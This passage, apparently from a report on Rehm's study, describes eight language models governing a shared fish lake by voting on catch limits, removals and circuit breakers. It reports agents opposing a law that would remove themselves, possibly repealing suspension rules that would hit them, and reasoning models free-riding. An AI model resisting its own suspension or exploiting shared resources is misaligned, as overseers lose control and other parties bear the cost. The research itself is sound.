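Rehm used eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3. Each played five runs per condition. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Groups that removed a member by law could still count as successes.

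| Final capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch per round | Catch that five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when there was enough fish for everyone, but the improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Laws helped little or not at all when fish were scarce. With a capacity of 56, the lake could feed only four agents, so a group without savings had to remove someone or let someone starve.

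The agents supported catch limits far more readily than removals. Catch limits made up 47 per cent of all proposals, and 35 per cent of them passed. Proposals to remove an agent named on the ballot made up 17 per cent, and 1.6 per cent of those passed. Most of these proposals were meant to reduce demand for fish, not to punish misconduct, so the result does not show that agents would refuse to suspend a defector. In a separate test of a fixed removal law, support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when Rehm told voters that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning, conditions the law did not meet.

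Allowing the models to reason at length raised success under the worst scarcity from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning removed at least one member. They survived because fewer agents needed fish, which does not show that they became more generous. The result does not contradict the finding that reasoning models free-ride, because the two studies measure different things.

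Giving the group a treasury of 100 units also raised success to 27.5 per cent, but ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. At the lowest capacity, the group was 7 fish short per round, so the treasury could cover the gap for 14 rounds. Letting one agent pass laws by itself made decisions faster, and every proposed removal took effect, but success rose to only 15 per cent.

Agents were much more likely to approve a removal when it was delayed. Rehm took a law from one of the runs and changed when it would remove an agent. The law received 8 per cent of votes when it removed a named agent at once, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen in a later crisis and the ballot named no one. Most voters understood what they were approving, since two thirds of the explanations for votes on the delayed version mentioned the removal.

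A circuit breaker resembles the delayed law because the governor sets its trigger before anyone knows which agents it will suspend. Agents may therefore accept such a rule more readily than a vote to exclude a particular agent. But once a suspension is imminent, they may try to repeal the rule, especially if it would suspend them. When Rehm told voters that the delayed law would remove them, their support for it fell by 39 percentage points, compared with less than 6 points when it would remove someone else.
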